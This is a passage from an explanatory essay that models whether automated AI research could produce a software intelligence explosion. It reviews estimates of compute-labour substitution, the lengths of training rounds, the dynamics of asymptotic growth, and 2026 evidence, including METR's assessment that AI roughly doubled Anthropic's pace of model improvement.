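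so $\sigma$ is the slope of a line through the data. They had 27 observations, one for each company and year. Staff numbers came from a business database, and pay came partly from financial statements and partly from job advertisements and salary websites.

This first version gave a $\sigma$ of 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But if researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, they learn less from a given amount of compute as the largest models grow. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw compute, by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimate fell to $-0.10$ with a standard error of 0.18. In the model $\sigma$ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

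The results differ because a unit of compute became cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at the largest scale became more expensive relative to wages because training runs grew so quickly. When companies bought more compute per employee, they were switching to a cheaper input if research depends on raw compute, but paying for an increasingly expensive input that they could not replace if it depends on large experiments.

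Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data and methods:

| Data or method | $\sigma$ with raw compute | $\sigma$ with large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

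They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. That is true of the last column, but in the column for raw compute, the new compute prices lower the estimate from above one to 0.89. At that value, research effort would have an upper limit, although with equal weights the limit would be more than 300 times the present level.

Whitfill and Wu call the matter unsettled because the data are unreliable, cover only four companies, and don't show which version is right. They point out that if raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. This seems to favour the second version, but their data can't support the test because they had no yearly figures for research compute. They set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Adjusting for training compute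 therefore removes most of the variation in research compute, whichever version is right.

The same assumption holds the number of large experiments constant throughout the decade. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The one-third ratio also looks very different from Denain and Wu's figures, in which OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs, though the two sources may define training differently. An error of the same size every year would not affect $\sigma$, but a change in the ratio over the decade would, and nobody has published figures that could rule out such a change.

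### Getting more from each experiment

Advocates of a software intelligence explosion reply that progress depends on what researchers learn from experiments, and that they could learn much more from the same chips. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiments to constrain progress even if AI labour were abundant, but thought AI could find significantly more insights with limited compute by choosing research directions better, removing subtle bugs and stopping unpromising runs early.

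These savings may be large, but they have a limit. If nine out of ten experiments are useless, a researcher who could always pick the useful one would work ten times as fast, but could not improve further in this way. Forethought thinks an overall limit below tenfold is implausible and one below thirtyfold is somewhat implausible. It bases this judgement partly on conversations with researchers, and concedes that a sceptic could reasonably accept a low limit.

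Running smaller experiments could save more compute. If results from experiments a thousandth of the size of a full training run carry over to the full run, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu include this size ratio in their model and show that a constant ratio doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion. For the acceleration to last, AI researchers would have to keep learning from smaller and smaller experiments.

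Small tests can also mislead. The transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, so a small test would have picked the right design but badly underestimated its value. A method that is worse at small scale but better at large scale would fail the test.

Better algorithms make experiments cheaper too, which Eth and Davidson consider a plausible way round the bottleneck. If efficiency $A$ doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and also twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs grow in proportion to $A$, and because doubling both inputs doubles $F$,

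$$F(AE, AL) = A\,F(E, L)$$

Here $\sigma$ makes no difference. Research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, and acceleration again requires only that $r$ exceed one.

Sceptics answer that experiments on earlier models aren't enough. A company with better algorithms also trains a better model, and if each experiment has to use a fixed fraction of the compute for the largest training run, efficiency gains don't increase the number of experiments. The disagreement is mainly about whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Chan and colleagues conclude that if they do, the limited data are evidence against a software intelligence explosion, but that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way.

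Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-full-size experiments now than it could ten years ago. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and there is no sign that it did.

This is good evidence against the claim that large experiments have always determined the rate of progress. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the number of researchers was growing quickly at the same time. If people were the scarcer input, progress could have continued despite the decline in large experiments, until experiments became scarce as well. A moderate slowdown might also have gone unnoticed, since Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for progress and had to assume it was constant.

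Forethought's other reply is that a company needs only one method that works. If new architectures take huge experiments, AI researchers can work on training data or on the software that lets a model use tools. A bottleneck would have to affect every method to stop an explosion, because the company would choose whichever one makes the best use of abundant thinking. This is a reasonable point about the beginning of the process, but whether it would last depends on how far the cheaper methods can go. METR's agents ran out of cheap improvements after a few thousand dollars.

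### Ratios outside experience

Most economic estimates of $\sigma$ come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two. With equal weights, doubling the labour multiplies output by 1.33 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, by 1.41 if it is 1, and by 1.46 if it is 2. Small measurement errors could hide these differences, but a thousandfold increase in labour would multiply output by 2, 32 and 266 respectively. The formula is also untested at such ratios, and economists chose it largely because it is convenient to work with.

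Studies that cover longer periods tend to find a higher $\sigma$. The economist Charles Jones, whose growth model underlies most estimates of $r$, suggested that businesses first struggle to use extra workers and later reorganize production around them. Forethought argues that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganize research in days or weeks. However, finding out which new way of doing research works best might itself take experiments.

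The estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them better or faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. Better researchers could raise the upper limit by learning more from each experiment. But the survey result is a guess about human researchers only.

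AI companies' compute per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude. If $\sigma$ were 0.5 and spending had started evenly divided between compute and researchers, a thousandfold increase in compute per researcher should have cut compute's share of an efficient budget to about 0.1%. Instead, compute probably still takes more than half. This makes a very low $\sigma$ for raw compute hard to believe.

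However, automation would push the ratio the other way, towards far more thinking per chip. A million AI researchers might not be able to make good use of a little compute, even though a few people can make good use of a lot. The argument is also weaker if progress depends on large experiments, because training runs grew along with the compute. Forethought itself is uncertain, estimating a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year.

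### Experiments on the experiments

The most direct test would randomly assign labour and compute to research teams and compare their progress. Ho and Whitfill propose randomizing compute budgets and testing how well algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure $\sigma$. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that using AI instead of human labour would reduce the cost, since running ten times as many agents is easier than hiring ten times as many people.

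It would be even cheaper for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The first two answers would indicate the weights on researchers and compute, and the third would show how much progress is lost to duplicated effort. But a manager would have to tell a 33% gain from a 46% gain to distinguish a $\sigma$ of 0.5 from one of 2. Asking about a hundredfold increase would separate the answers better, although no manager has experienced one.

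In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed these experiments as work for companies to do, and no company appears to have published one since. Researchers have built some of the tools. *RSIGym* (2026) gives an AI agent a budget to generate data, train models or evaluate them. Experimenters can change only the budget and measure how much the agent's results improve with more resources.

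*TasteVal* (2026) tests the quality of the thinking instead. An AI system or a human expert decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming. Each run has 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. Comparing better and worse researchers on the same budget shows how much good judgement improves results when compute is limited. Estimating $\sigma$ would also require varying the budget, for example by repeating the test with 4 and 400 hours.

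Observing how much compute agents use does not show whether more compute improves their results. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs by the same agent and model tended to score higher when they used more of their compute budget, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. The extra compute may have helped, or agents whose work was going well may have carried on for longer. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed their 40 experiments, by choosing methods that needed less compute. Assigning budgets at random would distinguish between the two explanations.

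Tests of this size leave out the disputed part of the problem. METR (2026) warns that agents may do well on textbook problems but still be unable to improve the highly optimized algorithms that leading companies use. Testing whether a discovery from cheap experiments works in the largest models requires a training run at that scale, which only a handful of companies can afford.

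## How long one round of improvement takes

Large training runs also take months, and most of the equations so far leave this out. In the Jones model, a better algorithm makes the AI workforce more productive as soon as someone finds it. A real company has to test the idea, train a new model with it, check that the model works and start using it for research. The generation time is the time from one improvement to the next one it helps produce. Rewriting the software that lets a model use tools can take seconds, improving the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades.

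In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative works out how the length of each round of improvement changes the kinds of acceleration that are possible.

### Acceleration without an asymptote

In the Jones equation for automated research, progress is proportional to a power of $A$. In equations of this form, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date.

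Other equations can give faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote. Ord's example is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A \ln A$$

The growth rate here is $\ln A$, which rises as $A$ rises, so $A$ eventually overtakes every exponential. Setting $u = \ln A$ gives $du/dt = u$, so $\ln A$ grows exponentially and $A(t) = A_0^{e^t}$. This soon becomes enormous, but it is finite at every time $t$.

Suppose $\ln A$ doubles every year. If $A$ starts at 2, it reaches 4 after one year, then 16, 256 and 65,536 in the following years. That is one doubling in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth. The average doubling time therefore halves each year, from 12 months in the first year to six weeks in the fourth, but never reaches zero.

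The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 that does have an asymptote. AIs that do research improve the chips they run on, so doubling the chips' speed also doubles the speed of their research. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. The doubling time halves with every doubling, whereas in Ord's example it halves only once a year.

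$A \ln A$ growth could occur if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same suggestion in 2003, and preferred this equation because it avoids infinity. But few smooth equations grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity in finite time. $A(\ln A)^{1.01}$ does reach it, and if ideas get harder to find, growth could easily drop below exponential. Ord thinks the possibility would deserve little more than a footnote if research really were a smooth process.

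### Ten rounds, fixed and shrinking

It becomes much more important when improvement happens in rounds. Write $A_n$ for capability after $n$ rounds, and let each round add an amount that depends on the current level:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

If every round takes four months, a company can complete only a finite number of rounds before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so growth has no vertical asymptote, however large the improvements become. With $f(A) = A^2$, the smooth equation reaches infinity at a finite date, but the version with fixed-length rounds grows only doubly exponentially. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

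An asymptote requires the length of a round to approach zero. In the table, one company's rounds always take four months. Another's first round takes four months, and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before.

| Round | Fixed rounds: finished after | Shrinking rounds: length | Shrinking rounds: finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 2 | 8 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
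| 3 | 12 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| 6 | 24 | 1.3 | 14.8 |
| 7 | 28 | 1.0 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.8 | 16.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.7 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.9 |

If each round doubles efficiency, both companies achieve a 1,024-fold gain, the first after 40 months and the second after less than 18. The second company's shrinking rounds can never take more than $4/(1-0.8) = 20$ months in total. If the rounds kept shrinking at this rate, the company would complete infinitely many of them by then.

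Rounds also have to shrink quickly enough. If the $n$th round takes $4/n$ months, round lengths approach zero, but a thousand rounds take 30 months, a million take 58, and the total grows without limit. Ord proves that the only requirements for an asymptote are that the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and that capability grows without bound. Even gains that shrink each round can meet the capability requirement, such as 1 in the first round, ½ in the second, ⅓ in the third and so on.

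A doubling time depends on both the length of a round and the size of the improvement, so it can't show which of them is changing. Suppose rounds stay at four months but the gains grow, from twofold in the first round to fourfold, eightfold and so on. Efficiency then rises 1,024-fold in 16 months, sooner than with the shrinking rounds in the table. By the tenth round it doubles every 12 days, compared with 16 days in the tenth shrinking round. An observer who tracked only doubling times would expect efficiency to reach infinity sooner with the fixed-length rounds, but with those rounds it never does.

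For the same reason, a few months of rising growth rates don't show that capability is approaching a vertical asymptote. If a measure of capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, the measure would still be finite on every date. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

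### What stops rounds from getting shorter

In the shrinking series, the 30th round would have to finish in about four and a half hours, including any testing and training. Many calculations in a training run can't start until earlier ones have finished. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment requires better technology, such as faster chips.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) builds this limit into a growth model. The Jones model accounts for duplicated effort, but in it a company can still reach any pace by adding enough researchers. Trammell considers this implausible, because no number of engineers joining a robot factory today could double its productivity in ten minutes. His model limits useful research effort to what people or AI systems can divide up, do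 simultaneously and combine. The total effort of a million AI researchers could easily exceed that limit if they kept repeating one another's experiments.

This ability can itself improve, and the outcome depends on how fast it does so:

- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
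- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

In this model, an $r$ above one, calculated from past growth, is therefore not enough to predict an explosion, although an $r$ below one still rules it out when other inputs are fixed. Automation could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, but hardly anyone has studied how quickly coordination would improve after that. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

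### What modellers mean by a singularity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. When physicists find a singularity in their equations, they often take it as a sign that the model stops applying before that point and that some factor it leaves out becomes dominant. A date at which an equation for AI progress reaches infinity is best read the same way.

Modellers can still defend such an equation. An exponential curve describes the early growth of many populations well, even though they later level off, and a curve with an asymptote could likewise fit AI progress over many orders of magnitude before it failed. In the shrinking series, 20 rounds of doubling raise efficiency a millionfold in 19.8 months. If progress stopped there because no further gains were possible, the curve would have been accurate for all but the last week of its 20 months.

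The defence is much weaker if rounds have a minimum length. If no round can take less than a month, the series departs from the curve after seven rounds, when efficiency has risen only 128-fold. From then on, efficiency doubles every month, which is extremely fast, but the doubling time no longer shrinks.

Ord thinks it plausible that progress would begin as an exponential at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortened each round of improvement, and settle into a faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter. It would eventually level off as capability approached a limit. Doubling times would shrink only while the rounds were getting shorter, so extrapolating that decline would give dates that were too early.

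An asymptote can also come from the choice of measure. If an AI system's error rate falls to zero on a certain date, the average time between its errors becomes infinite, while its success rate reaches 100%. Taking the logarithm of a measure that goes to infinity doesn't remove the asymptote, because the logarithm also goes to infinity. METR's time horizon is similar to the average time between errors. An infinite horizon would mean that a system never failed at METR's kind of task, however long the task was, but the system might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at creative work.

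### Recursive gain, hardness and delay

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (September 2026) puts the delay directly into a smooth equation, so that today's research depends on the AI capability of some months ago. The model measures capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. Its condition for self-amplifying progress is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma} > 1$$

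The recursive gain $a$ is how strongly an increase in AI capability raises the productivity of later research. A fraction $\chi$ of that benefit remains after testing, training and deployment. Frontier hardness, $\sigma$, is how quickly further improvements get harder as capability rises. When $\mathcal{R}$ is above one, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round.

The length of the delay, $\tau$, doesn't affect whether $\mathcal{R}$ exceeds one, but it limits the growth rate of the gains to at most $\ln \mathcal{R}/\tau$. If $\mathcal{R} = 1.5$ and the delay is six months, a small lead in capability can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. More chips or staff would bring growth closer to this maximum but not past it. Cutting the delay to three months would raise the maximum to about fivefold.

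Eventually $\mathcal{R}$ falls back below one because the model assumes a limit to what current methods can achieve, and hardness rises steeply near it. A new architecture could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

The paper simulates this with a delay of half a year. On its capability scale, today's AI is at 0, broadly competent AI at 0.5, much stronger AI at 0.8, and the limit at 1. Only the recursive gain varies. The peak values of $\mathcal{R}$ below follow from the paper's formulas.

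| Recursive gain $a$ | Peak $\mathcal{R}$ | Years to 0.5 | Years to 0.8 | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

These dates are not forecasts. The 24 years in the top row come from an expert survey whose median date for human-level AI was 2050, and half a year is only a plausible delay. There are no empirical estimates of the recursive gain or the hardness, so nobody can say which row is closest to reality.

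With $a = 0.5$, $\mathcal{R}$ never comes near one, yet AI still reaches the higher threshold 22 years sooner with feedback than without it. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that improvements are amplifying themselves. In the bottom row, AI goes from 0.5 to 0.8 in less time than the half-year delay, so no system that has reached 0.5 contributes to the research in between. A long generation time doesn't prevent a large jump if the systems already doing the research are productive enough.

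### Waiting for the next model to train

Davidson and Houlden's simulation compresses years of progress into months, and its fastest results are the most vulnerable to training delays. The median simulation run goes through 24 software doublings in just over seven months. If training a model takes 100 days, the company can train two models in sequence in that time. In the 41% of simulation runs that fit three years of progress into four months, it can train only one. Results like these require much shorter training times, or improvements that work without a new model.

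Some improvements don't require training a new model from scratch. A company can give its models better instructions and tools, train an existing model a little further, or find ways to run more copies on the same chips. Eth and Davidson expect companies to look harder for such methods if training becomes the bottleneck. Ord is sceptical about how far these methods can go. He thinks an agent that kept redesigning its own tools without changing the underlying model would soon stop improving.

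The other reply is that training will get faster. Epoch AI finds that training runs for the largest language models have instead lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. This trend has an economic limit, because a company that starts a run later can use better chips and algorithms. If their combined efficiency grows at a rate $g$, and a run can't adopt new methods once it has started, the best length for a run is $1/g$. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, this gives 8.6 months, which Epoch AI expects runs to reach around May 2027.

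The same formula also supports the view that runs will get shorter. If algorithms improved at ten times that rate, the best length would fall to about a month. Companies would have good reason to shorten their runs as progress sped up, even if they couldn't do the same training faster. But a month-long run on the same chips uses only about an eighth as much compute, so companies would be using some of the gain in efficiency to save time.

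In Eth and Davidson's example, a company could use a 30-fold gain in efficiency to cut a training run to a third of its length and increase effective compute tenfold. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of runs fits within 20 months. If each takes 25% less, they fit within eight months. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that shortening runs might conflict with making the AI researchers more capable, since efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve capability.

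Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining slows acceleration. Its central assumption is that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles, as in the earlier example with $r = 1.2$ and $\beta = 1$. Halving the training time as well requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The slowdown is greatest in the most explosive scenarios. In a case where one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the requirement to two.

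This calculation assumes that training has been getting shorter all along. Forethought also built a model in which full automation arrives suddenly, software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025, and training still takes months. It gives these times until capability reaches infinity:

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
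|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Much of the slowdown in this table occurs because the versions with retraining use half their compute for training, leaving only half for research. That alone would roughly double the times in the "no retraining" column, to 16, 10 and 2.6 months, which accounts for nearly all the slowdown when the first training run takes 30 days. When it takes 100 days, waiting lengthens the process by a further 60 to 80%.

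The model may still understate the delay, because the simulated company can keep training an existing AI system instead of starting again, and efficiency gains can speed up training indefinitely. Forethought warns that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if companies can't spread a training run over enough chips at once.

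## How strong the feedback loop was in 2026

Until 2026, researchers had little data for testing these models. AI companies then began to publish figures on how much their own systems helped them, and two groups used such figures to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The two estimates are roughly consistent, because a loop with about half the strength needed to sustain itself should roughly double the pace of progress.

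### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers:

- Returns to research, $r$, which they set to 1.
- The proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index. This is the number nobody knows.
- The points gained when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by one, which means that efficiency rises 2.72-fold. They use 6.5.

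The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds one. The unknown gain must therefore exceed $1/6.5 \approx 0.154$, so each extra point must raise AI research productivity by more than about 15%.

When efficiency doubles, the index rises by $6.5 \times 0.693 \approx 4.5$ points. With $r = 1$, the next doubling takes twice as much effort, so that gain must double research effort to keep the pace constant. AI engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity over the 16 points of progress since the launch of coding agents, which is one doubling every eight points, or about 9% per point. The loop's strength is then $4.5/8 \approx 0.56$.

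The result depends heavily on the fourfold figure. This table repeats the calculation for other gains over the same 16 points.

| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop | How much stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 1.1% | 0.07 | 13.5 times |
| 1.5-fold | 2.5% | 0.16 | 6.1 times |
| 2-fold | 4.3% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 4-fold | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
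| 8-fold | 13.0% | 0.84 | 1.2 times |
| 12-fold | 15.5% | 1.01 | already there |

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough back-of-the-envelope calculation. It rests on at least five assumptions:

- **Returns to research equal 1.** Ho and Whitfill's estimates lie above 1 before they allow for experiment compute and well below it afterwards. With an $r$ of 0.5 the threshold rises to 31% per point. With an $r$ of 1.8 it falls to 8.5%, and the loop is already strong enough.
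- **Efficiency adds 6.5 points per log unit.** This is at least consistent with recent history. If efficiency triples each year and training compute grows 4.1-fold, the index should rise by about 16 points a year, close to its actual pace. But if efficiency grew tenfold a year, the same 16 points would imply only 4.4 points per log unit. The estimate of $r$ would also double, and the two changes together would lower the threshold to about 11%.
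- **Engineers' reports measure a company's research effort.** They mostly describe how fast individuals get through their own work.
- **Every point helps as much as the last.** The 9% is an average since coding agents appeared, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising.
- **No other input becomes scarce.** If experiments or data run short, more capable AI will add less to research than it did before.

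The first two assumptions could move the estimate in either direction. The third probably overstates the loop's strength, and the fourth probably understates it. So an estimate of 0.56 doesn't establish a safety margin of 44%.

### Surveys, code and trials

In May, before anyone had used this kind of survey to calibrate the feedback loop, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of its models and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate productivity gains from AI.

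The best-known example is a trial METR ran in the spring of 2025, which Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes in detail. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20% more productive. They overestimated AI's effect by a factor of about $1.2 \times 1.19 \approx 1.43$. If the engineers behind the fourfold figure overestimated by the same factor, their real gain was 2.8-fold and the loop's strength was about 0.42.

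The trial can't show how much today's models help, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker and these developers knew their projects unusually well. METR considers even its later estimate of a 1.04 to 1.2 times speedup too low.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in October 2026. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, this doubling would put the feedback loop above the threshold if the two models were less than 4.5 points apart on the index.

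There are good reasons not to take it literally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that staff answered by adding emoji to a Slack message. METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Even an accurate answer would describe one person's work rather than the company's progress. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for chips to run it.

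The amount of code is a more objective measure, though it doesn't measure the code's value. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that the increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the eightfold figure implies for research. He assumed that code is as concise, and each line as useful, as before 2025, and applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR dispute his assumptions and his conclusion.

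The inference is plausible, but it depends on how much of the added code is useful and how much weight code has in research output. Suppose code has a weight of one third, everything else has a weight of two thirds, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one. Eight times as much code then doubles output, because $8^{1/3} = 2$. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code has only quadrupled, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. If code instead has a weight of one quarter, eight times as much useful code raises output by a factor of about 1.7. Kwa's lower limit is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about code quality, which cannot be tested by counting lines.

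The only randomized trial with a clear result used tools that are now well over a year old, and the newest figures come from emoji votes. Most of the evidence is compatible with a true gain of two- to fourfold, which puts the loop's strength between about 0.3 and 0.6.

### Help with research, and research without help

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical in an essay for the blog Noahpinion. Using his own model of the loop and the best data he could find, he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2. At that strength, under the formula used by Cunningham and colleagues, AI would have raised research effort only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points, rather than fourfold.

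Naam cites evidence on how much research AI can do alone. In OpenAI's records of internal research tasks, the models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes and was no better in July than over the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. Naam also points to a chart from Anthropic in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none of them autonomously.

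An agent with an 86% chance of succeeding at each short step would complete a 20-step project without failure only about 5% of the time, assuming that failures are independent and that it can't recover from them. A fully automated research programme would need a much higher success rate, or a reliable way to notice and fix mistakes.

But a person working with the same agent has to step in on only one short task in seven. If checking took no time and the agent's work were instant, that person could complete about seven times as many tasks. Real gains are smaller because people have to read the results and decide what to do next, and because longer tasks fail more often. OpenAI's records are therefore consistent with large productivity gains. They are strong evidence that full automation hadn't arrived, but much weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop, since people and AI systems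 working together can also produce feedback.

METR's training experiment, in which agents ran out of easy improvements, is consistent with this pattern. Anthropic employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though they also described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. He made little use of Anthropic's data in his later criticism of capability charts because, he complains, the company hadn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR saw some of the missing data.

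### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

According to the summary that Zvi reproduces, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, past measurements of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and the results of internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees on an agreed range of subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information, and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

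Access to unreleased models mattered because public releases can lag behind what researchers are using. METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October. These newer models make a lasting change in the trend more likely. The public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old pace.

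METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the statistical assumptions, both of which make a large difference. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

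The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case they make its later acceleration look larger than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the combined data a poor guide to Anthropic. The first explanation supports the lower estimate and the second supports the higher one, and the public data can't settle which is right.

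Most of the METR team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The judgement also drew on interviews and on internal evidence that METR can't publish. Before the assessment, METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing computing power. That makes it less likely that the team just found what it expected.

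METR says its figure of two could be too high, because the index concentrates on tasks with answers that a computer can check and growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. The figure could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again very recently and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

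A faster pace could have causes other than AI. The most obvious is faster growth in training compute, but METR was confident that this had not happened. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

If the pace of progress has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old pace. AI therefore speeds up progress by a factor of $2/1.2 \approx 1.7$. With METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the overall pace, this factor would be 1.2, and with the higher figure of 3 it would be 2.1.

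The 80% figure is a judgement, not a measurement. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up AI had caused. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Both could be right about their own teams. To separate the effects of AI and hiring, METR needed to know which people had contributed to which advances. Anthropic gave it some of this information, but readers can't see how METR used it.

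Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress requires four to nine times the research labour. Anthropic's staff have reported gains of 4, 6 and 12 times in successive surveys, which are roughly the size required. This only weakly supports METR's judgement, because METR considered those reports when making it.

METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding would matter a great deal for the dispute over experiments and thinking, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

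### The August risk report and the missing evidence

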